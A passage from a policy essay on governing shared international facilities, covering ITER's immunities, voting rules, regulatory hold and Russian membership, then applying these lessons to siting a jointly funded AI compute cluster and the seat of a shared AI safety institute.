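In every member's territory, the organisation's property, its staff and the members' representatives have the immunities the organisation needs to do its work. A French creditor, for example, should not be able to seize a magnet that India has paid for. Only the ITER Council can waive the organisation's immunity, and it must decide unanimously. The members agreed that the Council could not hold its first session until all seven had put the immunities into effect, so the project could not start without them. According to the European Commission,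 the United States put them into effect through an existing American law instead of joining the separate treaty.

Legal immunity would not physically stop a government that sent police to the site. This matters more for equipment with many other uses, such as AI chips, than for a reactor built to order.

The Director-General and the staff may not take instructions from any government, and the members have promised not to try to influence them. The Council appoints the Director-General unanimously for a five-year term, renewable once. The host therefore cannot choose the Director-General alone, though like any other member, it can block a candidate.

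Despite the immunities, French law applies on the site in a limited number of fields: health and safety, nuclear safety, radiation protection, licensing, nuclear substances, environmental protection and security against sabotage. ITER Organization's *Rapport d'information 2025 sur la sûreté nucléaire et radioprotection du site ITER* (2026) explains that the organisation is the nuclear operator and answers to the French government and its nuclear regulator for the reactor's safety. It thus has the same duties as a French company running a nuclear plant, even though seven members own it.

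This arrangement mainly protects people who live near Cadarache. It also spared the partners from writing their own nuclear safety code and finding inspectors to enforce it.

### Three votes out of nine

The Council decides some questions unanimously, including the total budget, changes to the cost shares and the admission of new members. On most others, the members try to reach consensus and vote if they fail. Europe had promised Japan a voting system that Europe could not dominate. The table gives the rules planned in 2006, as the European Commission described them, and their consequences.

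| | Construction | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 3 votes | 6 votes |
| Other members | 1 vote each | Japan and the United States 3 each, the other four 2 each |
| Needed for a decision | 6 of 9 votes | 11 of 20 votes, from at least four members |
| Allies Europe needs to win | any three | any three |
| Allies Europe needs to block a decision | one | two |
| Can the others decide without Europe? | only if all six agree | yes, even if one of them sides with Europe |

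During construction Europe pays almost half the cost but can lose a vote by six to three. Its influence is greater than this suggests. Suppose the members join a proposal one at a time, in random order, until it has six votes. Europe provides the decisive votes if it joins fourth, fifth or sixth, which happens in

3/7 ≈ 43 percent

of all possible orders. Each of the others is decisive in about 9.5 percent. These figures are very close to the shares of the construction cost, 45.5 and 9.1 percent. If Europe instead had five votes to everyone else's one, with a simple majority of six out of eleven, it would be decisive whenever it joined second to sixth, or 71 percent of the time. Votes in proportion to payments would therefore have given Europe far more influence than it paid for.

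The one important exception to these rules is that decisions related to French safety and licensing law require the consent of the host party, Europe. If the other six members wanted to save money by leaving out a shielding wall that the French regulator considered necessary, they would have the six votes but would still need Europe's consent. Without this exception, Europe's partners could order the organisation to break the law of the country where it operates.

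The exception has limits. The right of consent belongs to Euratom, so France has to act through its European partners. The right also doesn't let Europe make the other members pay for the wall. Europe would still need the support of three of them to include the cost in the annual budget, and of all six if the cost pushed the total budget beyond the agreed range. The regulator, however, can stop the work without a majority in the Council.

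### The hold on assembly in 2022

France's nuclear safety authority, ASN, had set several "hold points" in ITER's construction, at which the builders had to stop until it approved the next stage. On 1 February 2021 the ITER Organization asked for permission to start assembling the reactor inside the cryostat, the vacuum container that surrounds it. ASN had one year to decide. A week before the deadline it replied in *Demande d'engagement de l'assemblage des équipements du tokamak à l'intérieur du cryostat* (ASN, 2022) that assembly could not begin.

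Some of its objections concerned radiation. ITER expected to produce more neutrons over its lifetime than the maximum its designers had to allow for. ITER's radiation maps did not properly account for materials becoming more radioactive over time, and did not prove that workers in neighbouring rooms would be safe. The shielding design was also unfinished.

More shielding would put more weight on the 120-by-80-metre concrete slab under the reactor. ITER's calculations for the slab left out recent design changes and known damage, such as gaps between the slab and some of its earthquake bearings. They also left out the most severe type of earthquake that the regulator, ASN, wanted considered. ASN warned that it might be difficult to both protect workers and limit the load on the building.

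The last objection concerned the reactor vessel, a steel ring made of nine sectors. The first two sectors had arrived with the wrong dimensions in places, so the planned welding method might not work. ASN advised ITER to do nothing to the sectors that would be hard to reverse. It also recommended a thorough design review, with outside experts, before ITER applied again.

*Tokamak assembly hold point* (Perrier, 2022) gave a much milder account. Perrier, ITER's head of safety, called hold points a customary part of nuclear licensing, said the regulator's action had not affected the schedule so far, and expected to provide the key answers within months. ITER took the hold to cover only welding the sectors together, and in May it lowered the first sector into the reactor pit.

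Later events supported the regulator. Late in 2022 ITER announced manufacturing defects in the sectors and corrosion cracks in the cooling pipes of the thermal shields, which keep heat away from the magnets. The sector in the pit also needed repairs. ASN found that the handling of some of these faults showed a lack of safety culture. ITER did not finish repairing the vessel's thermal shields until July 2026 (ITER Organization, 2026). Since the repairs were needed anyway, the hold probably caused only a small part of the delay. It may even have saved time, because cutting welded sectors apart would have been much harder than lifting one out.

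ITER later proposed to prove the reactor's safety in stages, using results from each phase of operation to justify the next. In its report for 2024, ASN considered this suitable for an experiment but pointed out the industrial risk that the members might build and run the machine for years and then fail to get permission for the next phase. ITER planned to submit its new assembly application in 2026, according to ASNR, the authority that replaced ASN in 2025. ITER will now start welding only when all nine sectors are in place and clamped to each other. Seven had been installed by late November 2026, so the lack of permission was not yet delaying the welding.

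The regulator has also made concessions. On 14 April 2026 it agreed to exempt the vessel from French and European pressure-equipment rules, because magnetic forces, not water pressure, determine how strong it has to be. The head of the organisation had made this a priority soon after taking office in 2022, according to ITER Organization's *Key ruling on ITER vessel strengthens fit-for-purpose fusion regulatory approach* (2026). Britain, by contrast, regulates fusion machines like other uses of radioactive material outside the nuclear industry, according to Nuclear News' *ITER vacuum vessel exempted from fission-based regulation* (2026). Governments that choose a site therefore also choose a regulator, and the cost of complying with its rules can differ a great deal between candidate sites.

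A French authority can thus stop a project in which France has no vote of its own, and even a unanimous Council could not overrule it. There is no sign that the French government used this power to gain anything from its partners. It had good reason to want the work to continue, since Europe pays for much of any delay. The risk of abuse would be greater in a country where ministers can tell the regulator what to decide, because they could use a permit as a bargaining tool. Published reasons, such as those in ASN's letter, make such abuse easier to detect. A deadline is of limited use, because a regulator with incomplete evidence can meet it by refusing the permit.

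### Damage, dismantling and the end date

If the reactor harms people or property outside the project, the ITER Organization pays compensation to the extent that it is liable under the relevant law. It can use its annual budget and insurance. If these are not enough, the members must consult each other and can increase the budget if they all agree. Membership alone does not make any of them liable.

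Suppose an accident causes €1 billion of damage and insurance covers €200 million. If the members divided the remaining €800 million as they divide operating costs, Europe would pay €272 million and the others €528 million. Under the Agreement, a single member can block that payment. Most of the victims would probably live in France, and the French government would find it very hard to leave them uncompensated. An agreement that fixed each member's share of such a bill in advance would protect the host much better.

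France has more protection when the reactor closes. The ITER Organization must leave the plant in a condition France has agreed to, and it remains responsible until France accepts both the plant and the dismantling fund. France must then report to the members on the dismantling and continue to use the equipment only for peaceful purposes. If the members abandoned the project during construction, there would be no fund yet, but there would also be no radioactive reactor to dismantle.

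The Agreement is due to expire before the current plan ends, a problem that has received little attention. It came into force on 25 October 2007 for 35 years, and the Council can extend it by at most ten years, to October 2052. The current plan runs to 2059. Unless the members shorten the plan or write a new treaty, they will have to amend the Agreement, and all seven must ratify any amendment. Even the ordinary extension requires a unanimous decision by October 2036, soon after full scientific operation is due to start. Each member will then be able to demand something in return for its consent.

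### Why Russia is still a member

Since October 2017, ten years after the ITER Agreement came into force, any member except Euratom has been free to give notice of withdrawal. Leaving is therefore easier than the OECD suggested when it attributed Russia's continued membership to a ban on withdrawal during construction. A member that leaves still owes its full contribution to construction, so withdrawing before the reactor runs saves it little. If it leaves during operation, it also owes its share of the dismantling costs. Euratom, the host party, cannot withdraw, which reassures partners that have sent equipment to its territory.

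The Agreement has no clause for expelling or suspending a member. The other members could not add one without Russia's consent, because every member must approve amendments, and they could not dissolve the organisation without it either. In June 2022 the White House announced that it would wind down research cooperation with Russian state institutions, but it had no authority over Russia's place in ITER, as Ambrose reported. Three members of the European Parliament asked in May 2025 how the European Commission would end Russia's participation. The energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen, confirmed that Russia could not be excluded, according to press reports collected by the campaign site Leave Russia.

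Relations have since become closer. In June 2026 the ITER Organization and the Kurchatov Institute, a Russian state research centre, signed an agreement to cooperate on research, training and information exchange. In July Russia's science minister visited the site with a large delegation. Andersen (2026), in *Därför fortsätter samarbetet mellan ryska och europeiska forskare*, contrasts this with Russia's exclusion from the EU's own research programmes. On 3 December the head of the institute, Mikhail Kovalchuk, said that Russians would hold several management posts at Cadarache, according to *俄库尔恰托夫研究所所长：俄方代表将在ITER管理机构中担任多职位* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik that does not name the posts. Under the planned voting rules, Europe and one ally could block any senior appointment that came to a vote.

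Russia is responsible for 25 of the reactor's systems and kept delivering components after it invaded Ukraine, with some delays, according to Science|Business' *UK mulls associate membership of ITER fusion project after ditching full participation*. The accounts of ITER Organization (2025) show that it paid €2.8 million in cash in 2024, slightly more than Japan. Removing Russia would force the other members to find replacements for its unfinished components, some of which may have no other experienced manufacturer. The Agreement does not require members to break their own export controls, so they can still refuse to share sensitive technology.

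European Pravda's *The unpeaceful atom* (2026), a Ukrainian criticism of Europe's nuclear ties with Russia, calls for at least an open political debate about Russia's participation. That is reasonable, but a debate would not create a legal way to exclude a member. The members of a new facility would have to agree on one beforehand, when none of them expects to be excluded.

CERN had more freedom because Russia was only an observer there. The laboratory suspended that status on 8 March 2022, two weeks after the invasion of Ukraine. In December 2023 its council decided not to renew the cooperation agreement with Russia, which expired the following year, according to Physics Today. AIP reported that more than 1,100 scientists from Russian institutions were working on CERN's experiments when the war began. About 90 found posts with European or American institutions and could stay, while roughly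 100 doctoral students had to leave. CERN and its partners also had to cover Russia's planned contributions, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine*.

Breaking with Russia also hurt CERN, but CERN could do it because the agreement had a renewal date. ITER's Agreement gives its members no such opportunity before 2042. A fixed term with renewal suits a partner that sends scientists and modest sums, but a partner that builds essential components has to stay until it has delivered them.

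### A treaty organisation or a company

Governments can also run a shared facility as a company under the host's law. European XFEL, for example, is a German limited company backed by an agreement between governments.

| | Treaty organisation, such as ITER | Company under the host's law, such as European XFEL |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of creation | slow, because every member must ratify | weeks to register, though the agreement between governments takes longer |
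| Tax | usually exempt, as are staff salaries | ordinary rules, unless the host grants an exemption |
| Staff | the members set the rules, and contracts are often short | the host's labour law, social insurance and courts apply |
| Protection from the host | immunities that the host cannot change alone | depends on the host's courts and on the shareholders' agreement |

ITER's Agreement came into force 28 months after the choice of Cadarache. The members shortened the wait by agreeing to apply it provisionally from signing, as far as their own laws allowed. Each could leave this arrangement with 120 days' notice. A treaty therefore need not delay the first work by years, although few governments will pay for expensive components before ratification.

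Exempting staff from tax helps an organisation recruit abroad, but local engineers who take home less for the same work may resent it. Staff of a treaty organisation also have less security than a company's employees, who have the same rights as other local workers. ITER's contracts last up to five years at a time, and its immunity makes it difficult for employees to sue it in a French court, so they need a fair internal appeal procedure.

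The main concern with a company is the host's control over it. If votes at European XFEL were proportional to payments, Germany could pass ordinary resolutions alone, so the smaller partners need higher thresholds in the company's statutes. German legislators can also change tax or labour law without asking the partners. Partners may accept this in a country with reliable courts, and using a company spares them a long negotiation. They would find it much harder to accept if they feared the host's government.

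Setting up a facility as a company does not make it easy to remove an unwanted partner either. Cramer, who studies the politics of large research facilities, names two companies in Germany, European XFEL and FAIR, as the facilities with the deepest links to Russia. Each shareholder owns part of the company, so the others need a clause that lets them suspend an unwanted partner's votes or buy its shares.

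The European Union has offered a third form since 2009, the European Research Infrastructure Consortium, which the European Spallation Source uses. A consortium has legal personality throughout the Union and is exempt from value-added tax, and its members do not have to ratify a new treaty. The form is less suitable for a global project because countries outside the Union would have to accept a body governed by EU law.

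### A checklist of clauses

| Clause | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| Site services in stated quantities, free or at proven cost | the host raises its prices once the facility cannot move |
| Immunity for property and staff before the first council meeting | a court or ministry seizes partners' equipment or puts pressure on staff |
| A closed list of host laws that apply to the organisation | the host uses unrelated laws to control the research |
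| An independent regulator that publishes its reasons | the host's government trades a permit for concessions |
| Less than a majority of votes for the host | the host runs the facility alone |
| Host's consent to decisions about compliance with its law | the partners order the organisation to break that law |
| Fixed shares of any damages above the insured amount | one member blocks compensation and the host's taxpayers pay |
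| Full payment for construction from a member that leaves | the remaining members have to finance its components |
| Suspension on narrow grounds, by a large majority without the member concerned | partners have to keep working with a government they have sanctioned |
| Licences and drawings that remain valid after a member leaves | nobody else can repair or replace its components |
| An exception for national export controls | a member has to break either the agreement or its own law |
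| A dismantling fund with regular independent cost estimates | the host inherits a plant without enough money to remove it |
| A term with room for long delays | the agreement expires before the research is finished |
| Binding arbitration if mediation fails | a dispute over money continues for years while the work waits |

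## Choosing a site for a shared AI compute cluster

An AI compute cluster is a large group of processors for training and running AI models. If several governments paid for one, most of its users would never need to visit it. Europe and Japan shared Helios, a supercomputer for fusion research, in this way under the ITER site bargain. It ran in Rokkasho from January 2012 to December 2016.

### Helios in Rokkasho

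As part of Europe's contribution to the Broader Approach, France's atomic energy commission, the CEA, bought the machine from the French manufacturer Bull and provided its operation and maintenance. Japan provided the building, cooling plant, electricity and user support. Clement Lorenzo's *The Role of HPC in Broader Approach Activities in Fusion* describes this division. Japan, as host, thus paid for everything that had to stay at the site and bore the risk of rising electricity prices.

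Each side received half of the computing time. For the first round, European scientists submitted 50 proposals and Japanese scientists 44, and a joint committee selected 58. Almost all users worked remotely, according to Fusion for Energy's *The sunset of “Helios”*, and the partners held training sessions on both continents. Rokkasho's remoteness, which Europeans had objected to when it was proposed as the reactor site, therefore hardly affected users. In some weeks the machine was more than 98 percent busy, and scientists used it for 639 peer-reviewed papers.

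The computer soon became outdated. It was among the fastest in the world when it passed its acceptance tests in December 2011, and it ranked twelfth the following June. Preparations had taken more than four years, almost as long as its working life. When it closed, Europe gave its fusion scientists time on another machine, Marconi, and Japan bought its own. Around 2020 the two sides were discussing another joint computer for 2022 or 2023, and Europe's experts had to show what it would offer beyond a computer that Europe bought alone. Partners in a fusion reactor rarely have to make that case, because few governments could pay for a reactor alone.

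### How Europe chooses hosts for computing

Europe now buys shared computers through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), an EU body in Luxembourg. Its board consists of the European Commission, 38 participating states and three private members. On 30 July 2026 it opened a competition for up to seven "AI gigafactories", according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). Each is a data centre that must eventually hold at least 75,000 advanced processors, counted in Nvidia H100 equivalents. JUPITER in Germany, EuroHPC JU's most powerful computer for AI, has about 24,000 processors.

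Companies choose the sites. A consortium proposes a location, raises the money and runs the facility. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) gives an expected cost of at least €4–5 billion. The EU and the states promise to buy computing time for five years once the facility works, but they do not pay for construction.

| | Medium-sized facilities | Large facilities |
|---|---|---|
| Number planned | 4 | 3 |
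| Processors in the first phase | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Processors in the second phase | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money for each, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money for each, second phase | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |
| Power for the computers, second phase | 120 megawatts | 150 megawatts |
| Deadline for bids | 4 February 2027 | 3 December 2026 |

The EU pays at most 17 percent of the cost of a facility's computing equipment, and one or more states must pay at least as much. A large facility can therefore receive the maximum €1 billion from the EU only if its equipment costs at least about €5.9 billion. The EU has committed €1 billion in total for the first phase of all seven facilities. The other €4 billion depends on its budget after 2027, as Open Future explains in *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026).

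A government that wants a facility has to promise its share before anyone knows the winners. Under the timetable planned in EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026), governments would give provisional sums when the competition opened and binding ones six weeks before it closed. France said on the opening day that it would buy €100 million of computing from whichever project in France won, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*. That amount would match the EU's contribution to the first phase of a medium-sized facility.

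If no project wins on a state's territory, the state keeps the money it promised. It may still buy time at the winning facilities on the jointly agreed terms, as EuroHPC JU told governments before the competition, but it gets no other compensation. Japan would hardly have accepted so little for losing ITER in 2005, but there was only one reactor to compete for, and Japan had to help pay for it after losing. Agence Europe lists ten participating countries, five for each size of facility, and eight more that contribute to the medium-sized ones. If each facility stands in a single country, at least three of the ten will not host one.

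A host state might not pay a premium. It spends more than a state without a facility, but it receives computing time in return and may resell it, so the premium is close to zero if the price is fair.

Consortia can also spread one facility over several countries, with at most one site in each. At least one site must reach 75,000 processors by the second phase, and each host state supports only the site on its own territory. If only one site is full-sized, the EU divides its money in proportion to the number of processors at each site. If a large facility had 40,000 processors in one country and 10,000 in another, its first €200 million from the EU would be split into €160 million and €40 million.

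*Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nokia and four other companies plan a joint bid with sites in Oulu in Finland, Iru in Estonia, Valmiera in Latvia and a place in Sweden that is still undecided. All four states have put their money into the medium-sized group, so the bid presumably belongs there. A candidate region can avoid competing with its neighbours by bidding with them, as Denmark did when it joined Sweden's bid for the European Spallation Source.

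### Deadlines and access

In October 2026, EuroHPC JU moved the original deadline of 12 November to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The absence of bids is weak evidence of a lack of interest, since companies often submit large bids in the last few days. On 5 November, EuroHPC JU gave the medium-sized group until 4 February 2027 so that governments could finish their budget procedures and commit their money. For technical reasons, the notice in EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) also required bidders to resubmit everything already in the system.

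Bidding for the large facilities was due to close on 3 December 2026, which leaves no time for an award before 2027. The contest for medium-sized facilities has been delayed by twelve weeks in total. A contest that requires binding offers from governments has to wait for the slowest of them to approve its budget.

Some companies doubt the business case. Bernhard reports in *Ausverkauft* that Timotheus Höttges, the head of Deutsche Telekom, set conditions for bidding because he thought the tender promised too little use of the machines. His company would gain from better terms, but the concern is reasonable because governments buy only part of the capacity and the operator has to sell the rest. Open Future expects the customers large enough to fill the remaining capacity to include the American cloud companies that Europe wants to depend on less.

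The governments' access share also doesn't guarantee them many processors at the same time, which they need to train a very large model. The operator only has to make its best efforts to provide the processors in one block, and it also has commercial customers to serve. A government that has bought 10 percent of the year's hours may therefore never get the whole machine for five weeks. If five governments owned a cluster together, they could reserve such blocks in its founding agreement.

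### Five governments and €10 billion

In a hypothetical example, five governments build a cluster for €10 billion. Processors and other computing equipment cost €7 billion, and the building, cooling and grid connection cost €3 billion. Each government gets a fifth of the computing hours.

Under ITER's ratio, the host pays five times as much as each other member. With one host and four others, the cost divides into nine parts:

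host: 5/9 × €10 billion = €5.56 billion

each other member: 1/9 × €10 billion = €1.11 billion.

Under a similar-sounding rule, the host pays half and all five members, including the host, split the rest equally. The host then pays €5 billion + €1 billion = €6 billion, and each other member pays €1 billion. The host premium is 50 percentage points under this rule and 44 under ITER's ratio, a difference of more than €500 million. Negotiators who agree that "the host pays half" should therefore write down at once who shares the other half.

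Under a third rule, loosely based on Helios, the host pays for the building and electricity, and all five split the cost of the machine equally.

The table extends the example to ten years of operation. It assumes that construction costs 30 percent more than planned, for the site and the equipment alike, and that the members replace the equipment once, after five years, for another €7 billion. EuroHPC JU treats five years as the normal period for writing off such equipment. The cluster draws 300 megawatts day and night, twice the minimum for one of Europe's large gigafactories, at €80 per megawatt-hour. This costs

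300 × 8,760 × €80 = €210 million a year.

In each cell the host's payment comes first and each other member's second, in billions of euros. Small differences are due to rounding.

| | Total | ITER's ratio | Host pays half, all share the rest | Host pays for site and power, all share the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction as planned | 10.0 | 5.56 / 1.11 | 6.00 / 1.00 | 4.40 / 1.40 |
| Overrun of 30 percent | 3.0 | 1.67 / 0.33 | 1.80 / 0.30 | 1.32 / 0.42 |
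| New equipment after five years | 7.0 | 3.89 / 0.78 | 4.20 / 0.70 | 1.40 / 1.40 |
| Electricity for ten years | 2.1 | 1.17 / 0.23 | 1.26 / 0.21 | 2.10 / 0 |
| Total | 22.1 | 12.28 / 2.46 | 13.26 / 2.21 | 9.22 / 3.22 |

New equipment and electricity add €9.1 billion, nearly as much as the original budget. An agreement that divides only construction costs would leave out two fifths of the total cost. ITER's members lowered the host's share for the operating years, and members of a cluster would have more reason to do so, because they would have to buy most of the machine again.

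The overrun also needs a different rule from ITER's, because a host can be responsible for a building that costs too much but has little influence on the world price of processors. Under the third rule, the host alone pays the €0.9 billion by which the site exceeds its budget, and everyone shares the €2.1 billion for equipment.

ITER's ratio seems too high for a computing cluster. At that ratio, the host would pay €4.44 billion more than an ordinary member, which is more than the planned budget for the building, cooling and grid connection. Much of the money spent at Cadarache went to firms in France, but most of the cluster's money would go to chip makers, probably abroad, and a data centre needs few staff once it is running. A government that still offered such a premium would presumably value control over the machine, which should worry its partners.

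The host's premium also depends on how members divide the computing hours. If the five members divide them equally, each gets €2 billion worth of capacity from a €10 billion machine. Under ITER's ratio, the host pays €3.56 billion more than that, and each of the others pays €0.89 billion less. If members instead received hours in proportion to their payments, the host would get 56 percent of the hours and pay no premium. Members can choose any division between these two, and each percentage point of access corresponds to €100 million of construction cost.

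That makes access a convenient way to compensate the losing candidate. Three extra percentage points of access would be worth about €300 million, a little less than Europe's contribution to the Broader Approach. The host could provide the extra access from the first day of operation, and the losing candidate could check the logs to confirm it. The access should be set as a share of whatever equipment is in use, because hours on the original processors would lose most of their value before the replacements arrived.

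Electricity prices matter when the members choose between sites. If power is €40 per megawatt-hour cheaper at one of them, choosing it would save about €105 million a year. Over ten years that is just over €1 billion, almost as much as an ordinary member would contribute to the planned construction. This saving would be one of the first things to work out, along with when the grid operator can connect the site.

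### What a long dispute would cost

ITER's eighteen-month deadlock delayed fusion scientists, but the design they wanted to build in 2003 was still worth building in 2005. A delay of the same length in AI would span several generations of models.

METR, which evaluates AI models, gives a measure of the pace in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). It estimates the length of task, in the working time of a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. On METR's mostly software tasks, that length doubles about every 3.6 months. Eighteen months therefore contain

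18/3.6 = 5 doublings,

and the length of task grows by a factor of 2⁵ = 32. This is a measure of models, and processors do not improve nearly as fast. But governments would build the cluster in order to train, run or test such models, and a plan based on the models of one year could be out of date before they chose a site.

The processors lose value too. If the members bought €7 billion of equipment before agreeing on a site, and wrote it off evenly over five years, eighteen months in a warehouse would cost them €2.1 billion. They should therefore order the equipment last. They can also specify performance instead of a product, as EuroHPC JU has done. It counts capacity in H100 equivalents but expects bidders to install newer chips, and it requires that the price for a given amount of computing not rise in the second phase.

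One might expect faster ageing to bring candidates to agreement sooner. In the earlier example of two governments competing for one site, delay cost each of them 1 a year and the deadlock lasted two years on average. If delay costs 3 a year, each government concedes at a rate of three quarters per year instead of one quarter, and the average falls to

1/(3/4 + 3/4) = 2/3 of a year, or eight months.

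The dispute is shorter, but the two governments lose three times as much each month, so their combined loss is still 2 × 3 × 2/3 = 4. Agreeing on a rule for choosing the site before anyone bids is therefore worth as much for a cluster as it would have been for ITER.

The example also assumes that a government gets nothing if the joint project fails. That was roughly true for most ITER members, but rich governments and companies can buy their own clusters. One French group planned to invest about $10 billion in a gigafactory, according to The Next Web's *French companies bid $10bn*. A candidate host that loses patience can therefore leave and build at home. Its threat to do so is more believable than Europe's was in 2004, and the partners have less to gain from staying together unless the joint machine is much larger than any of them would buy alone.

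### Results that members want to keep

ITER's members all have the same right to the results of its experiments, and they can all read the same paper. In a shared cluster, by contrast, two members cannot use the same processor at once. A member that trains a valuable model may also want to sell it or keep it secret. The cluster's founding agreement would have to state who owns a model, who may see the data, and what the operator may record about each member's work.

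Military uses make this harder. EuroHPC JU allows work with both civilian and military applications at the gigafactories, under stricter security, but does not require the gigafactories to handle classified information. It also wants operators to check who their users are. Users from outside the EU need approval if their access could harm the Union's security or other strategic interests. That approval must come from a body with one representative of the Commission and one from each national authority that buys computing time.

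ITER could include China, Russia and the United States because fusion was decades from commercial use. Governments that see advanced AI as a source of military power would probably accept a much narrower group of partners. They might also keep their most sensitive work at home and use the shared machine for research they are willing to publish, as the users of Helios did.

### What the host controls

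A host could stop the cluster by cutting its electricity. ITER's host agreement guarantees a supply, and a cluster needs a similar clause, but the cluster would need power much sooner and around the clock. If €7 billion of equipment is written off over five years, each day without power wastes about €3.8 million. A government may cut the supply without wanting to harm its partners, for example by disconnecting a data centre rather than households in a cold winter. The members could agree in advance how many hours a year the host may interrupt the supply, and require it to make up for any longer interruption with computing time from its own share. The host also loses computing time when the machine stops, which gives it some reason to avoid interruptions.

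Export licences can give power to a country that is neither the host nor a member. Most advanced AI processors are American designs, and EuroHPC JU told bidders that operators using them would have to comply with any restrictions the United States places on their use. The European Commission has signed letters of intent with the American companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure a supply, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), but these letters do not commit the American government to grant licences. An ITER member delivers a magnet once, whereas a cluster needs new processors about every five years. The exporting country can refuse each order or add conditions to it.

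China may soon have similar powers over some AI technology. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers running restricted models abroad, but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It also exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers.

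If the draft became law, a Chinese member might need a licence to install one of its own restricted models on a shared cluster in another country. If the cluster were in China, foreign members could use the model through a programming interface, and no licence would be needed. But those members would have to send their own data and models to China, and American rules might keep the best processors out. The choice of site therefore determines which licences the members need. They should obtain these before they commit to a host, including, as far as possible, the licences for replacement equipment.

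Physical access is the hardest of these powers to limit. Whoever controls the building can remove processors, copy stored models or tamper with the machines. EuroHPC JU plans to forbid operators from moving processors elsewhere without its consent. A contract term like this restrains a company, but a host government could ignore it.

Encryption helps protect stored data if each member keeps its keys in its own country. But a processor normally has to decrypt data to work on them, so members must then trust the protection built into the chip and the people who maintain it. A mixed team of guards and technicians from several members would make secret tampering harder but could not stop an open seizure. Members that consider seizure a real risk should choose another host or avoid keeping everything in one country.

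### One site or several

A single site is best for the largest training runs, because the processors exchange data constantly and shorter links are faster. It also needs only one building, one maintenance team and one set of guards, and leaves only one place from which someone could steal a model.

However, dividing the cluster solves much of the site dispute, and a cluster loses less from division than a reactor would. Suppose the five governments get 200,000 processors for their €10 billion and put 150,000 at a main site and 50,000 at a second site in the country that lost the contest. A training run that could have used all 200,000 takes about a third longer on the main site alone. Smaller jobs slow down very little, even when many run at the same time.

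The two hosts can share the premium. If the hosts pay half of the cost in proportion to their processors, and all five members share the other half equally, the payments are

main host: ¾ × €5 billion + €1 billion = €4.75 billion

second host: ¼ × €5 billion + €1 billion = €2.25 billion

each other member: €1 billion.

The second site also adds costs for another building, more staff and a fast connection. If these came to €300 million, the members would spend roughly what Europe paid for the Broader Approach, and the losing candidate would host part of the machine itself. Two sites also put less strain on each electricity grid. If one host cuts the power or seizes the processors at its site, the other members still have those at the other site, and the other host can threaten to do the same. The members are less protected against the main host, which holds three times as many processors as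 the second.

Splitting the cluster into five equal sites would divide it too much. Each site would have 40,000 processors, and the largest training run would take about five times as long as on the undivided machine. Every government would have a facility in its own country and little reason to keep paying for the others. The Nordic-Baltic consortium faces a milder version of this problem. EuroHPC JU requires one site to have at least 75,000 processors, which limits how evenly the companies can spread the machines, so three of the four countries may get much smaller sites than the fourth.

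## Choosing a seat for a shared AI safety institute

An AI safety institute tests AI models for dangerous abilities and studies how to make them safer. It is even easier to divide than a computing cluster because it consists mainly of people, who can use computers in another country. It is also cheap, since Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the largest, has had about £66 million a year, roughly a tenth of what Fusion for Energy paid out in 2025.

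The host of such an institute gains few building contracts but does gain influence. Its officials can meet the director at short notice, and its experts can take a job there without moving house. They may also hear about a worrying test result before anyone else. But unlike ITER, the institute can leave if the host treats it badly.

The low cost creates an unusual problem. Suppose ten governments share an institute that costs €100 million a year. If the host pays five times as much as each other member, as at ITER, its share is

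5/14 × €100 million = €35.7 million,

and each of the others pays €7.1 million. Many governments could afford that, and a rich one could easily pay the whole €100 million. ITER's members needed a host that would pay enough. The members of an institute may have to stop a host from paying so much that the institute comes to depend on it.

### How Abu Dhabi won the renewable energy agency

Seventy-five governments founded the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) in Bonn on 26 January 2009. A day later, before any government had made a formal offer, IRENA's preparatory commission agreed on how to choose an interim seat (IRENA 2009). Candidates had to send sealed offers by 30 April. A committee of up to five governments that were not bidding would summarise the offers, and the commission would then try to reach consensus. If that failed, its members would vote by secret ballot and eliminate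 the last-placed candidate in each round.

Many of the criteria concerned the agency's staff and visitors. Bidders had to state how quickly they issued visas, whether family members could take local jobs, and how much schools and housing cost. They also had to separate unconditional funding from funding earmarked for particular purposes. That distinction would matter a great deal for an AI institute, because a host that pays only for certain tests can steer the research even if it has no extra votes.

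The United Arab Emirates started campaigning early, sending embassies a paper in support of Abu Dhabi in February. US Embassy Abu Dhabi's *UAE Request to Host IRENA Headquarters* (2009) includes a translation. The paper praised the city's position between East and West and the plans for Masdar City, a new district meant to produce no carbon emissions or waste. Abu Dhabi offered to cover the costs of the headquarters, according to DW's *UAE on top*, and The National reported that the offices in Masdar City would be rent-free. The UAE government also committed $350 million in cheap loans for renewable energy projects that IRENA helps to select. The loans amount to fourteen times the agency's whole budget for 2011, though delegates in 2009 may not have been counting on them.

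Denmark withdrew in June 2009, and officials told Recharge that only Bonn and Masdar City had serious support. Germany and Austria withdrew at the meeting in Egypt at the end of the month, moments before the vote. Abu Dhabi got the headquarters, Bonn a centre for innovation and technology, and Vienna an office for liaison with the United Nations and other organisations. The German environment minister, Sigmar Gabriel, called this a "fair and appropriate compromise". Two years later Germany itself proposed making Abu Dhabi the permanent seat, according to IRENA's *First session of the Assembly*.

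Money was probably not the only reason for the result, since most international agencies were in rich Western countries and many of IRENA's members were outside that group. But no European candidate seems to have matched the offer, which included free offices that the members had little reason to refuse.

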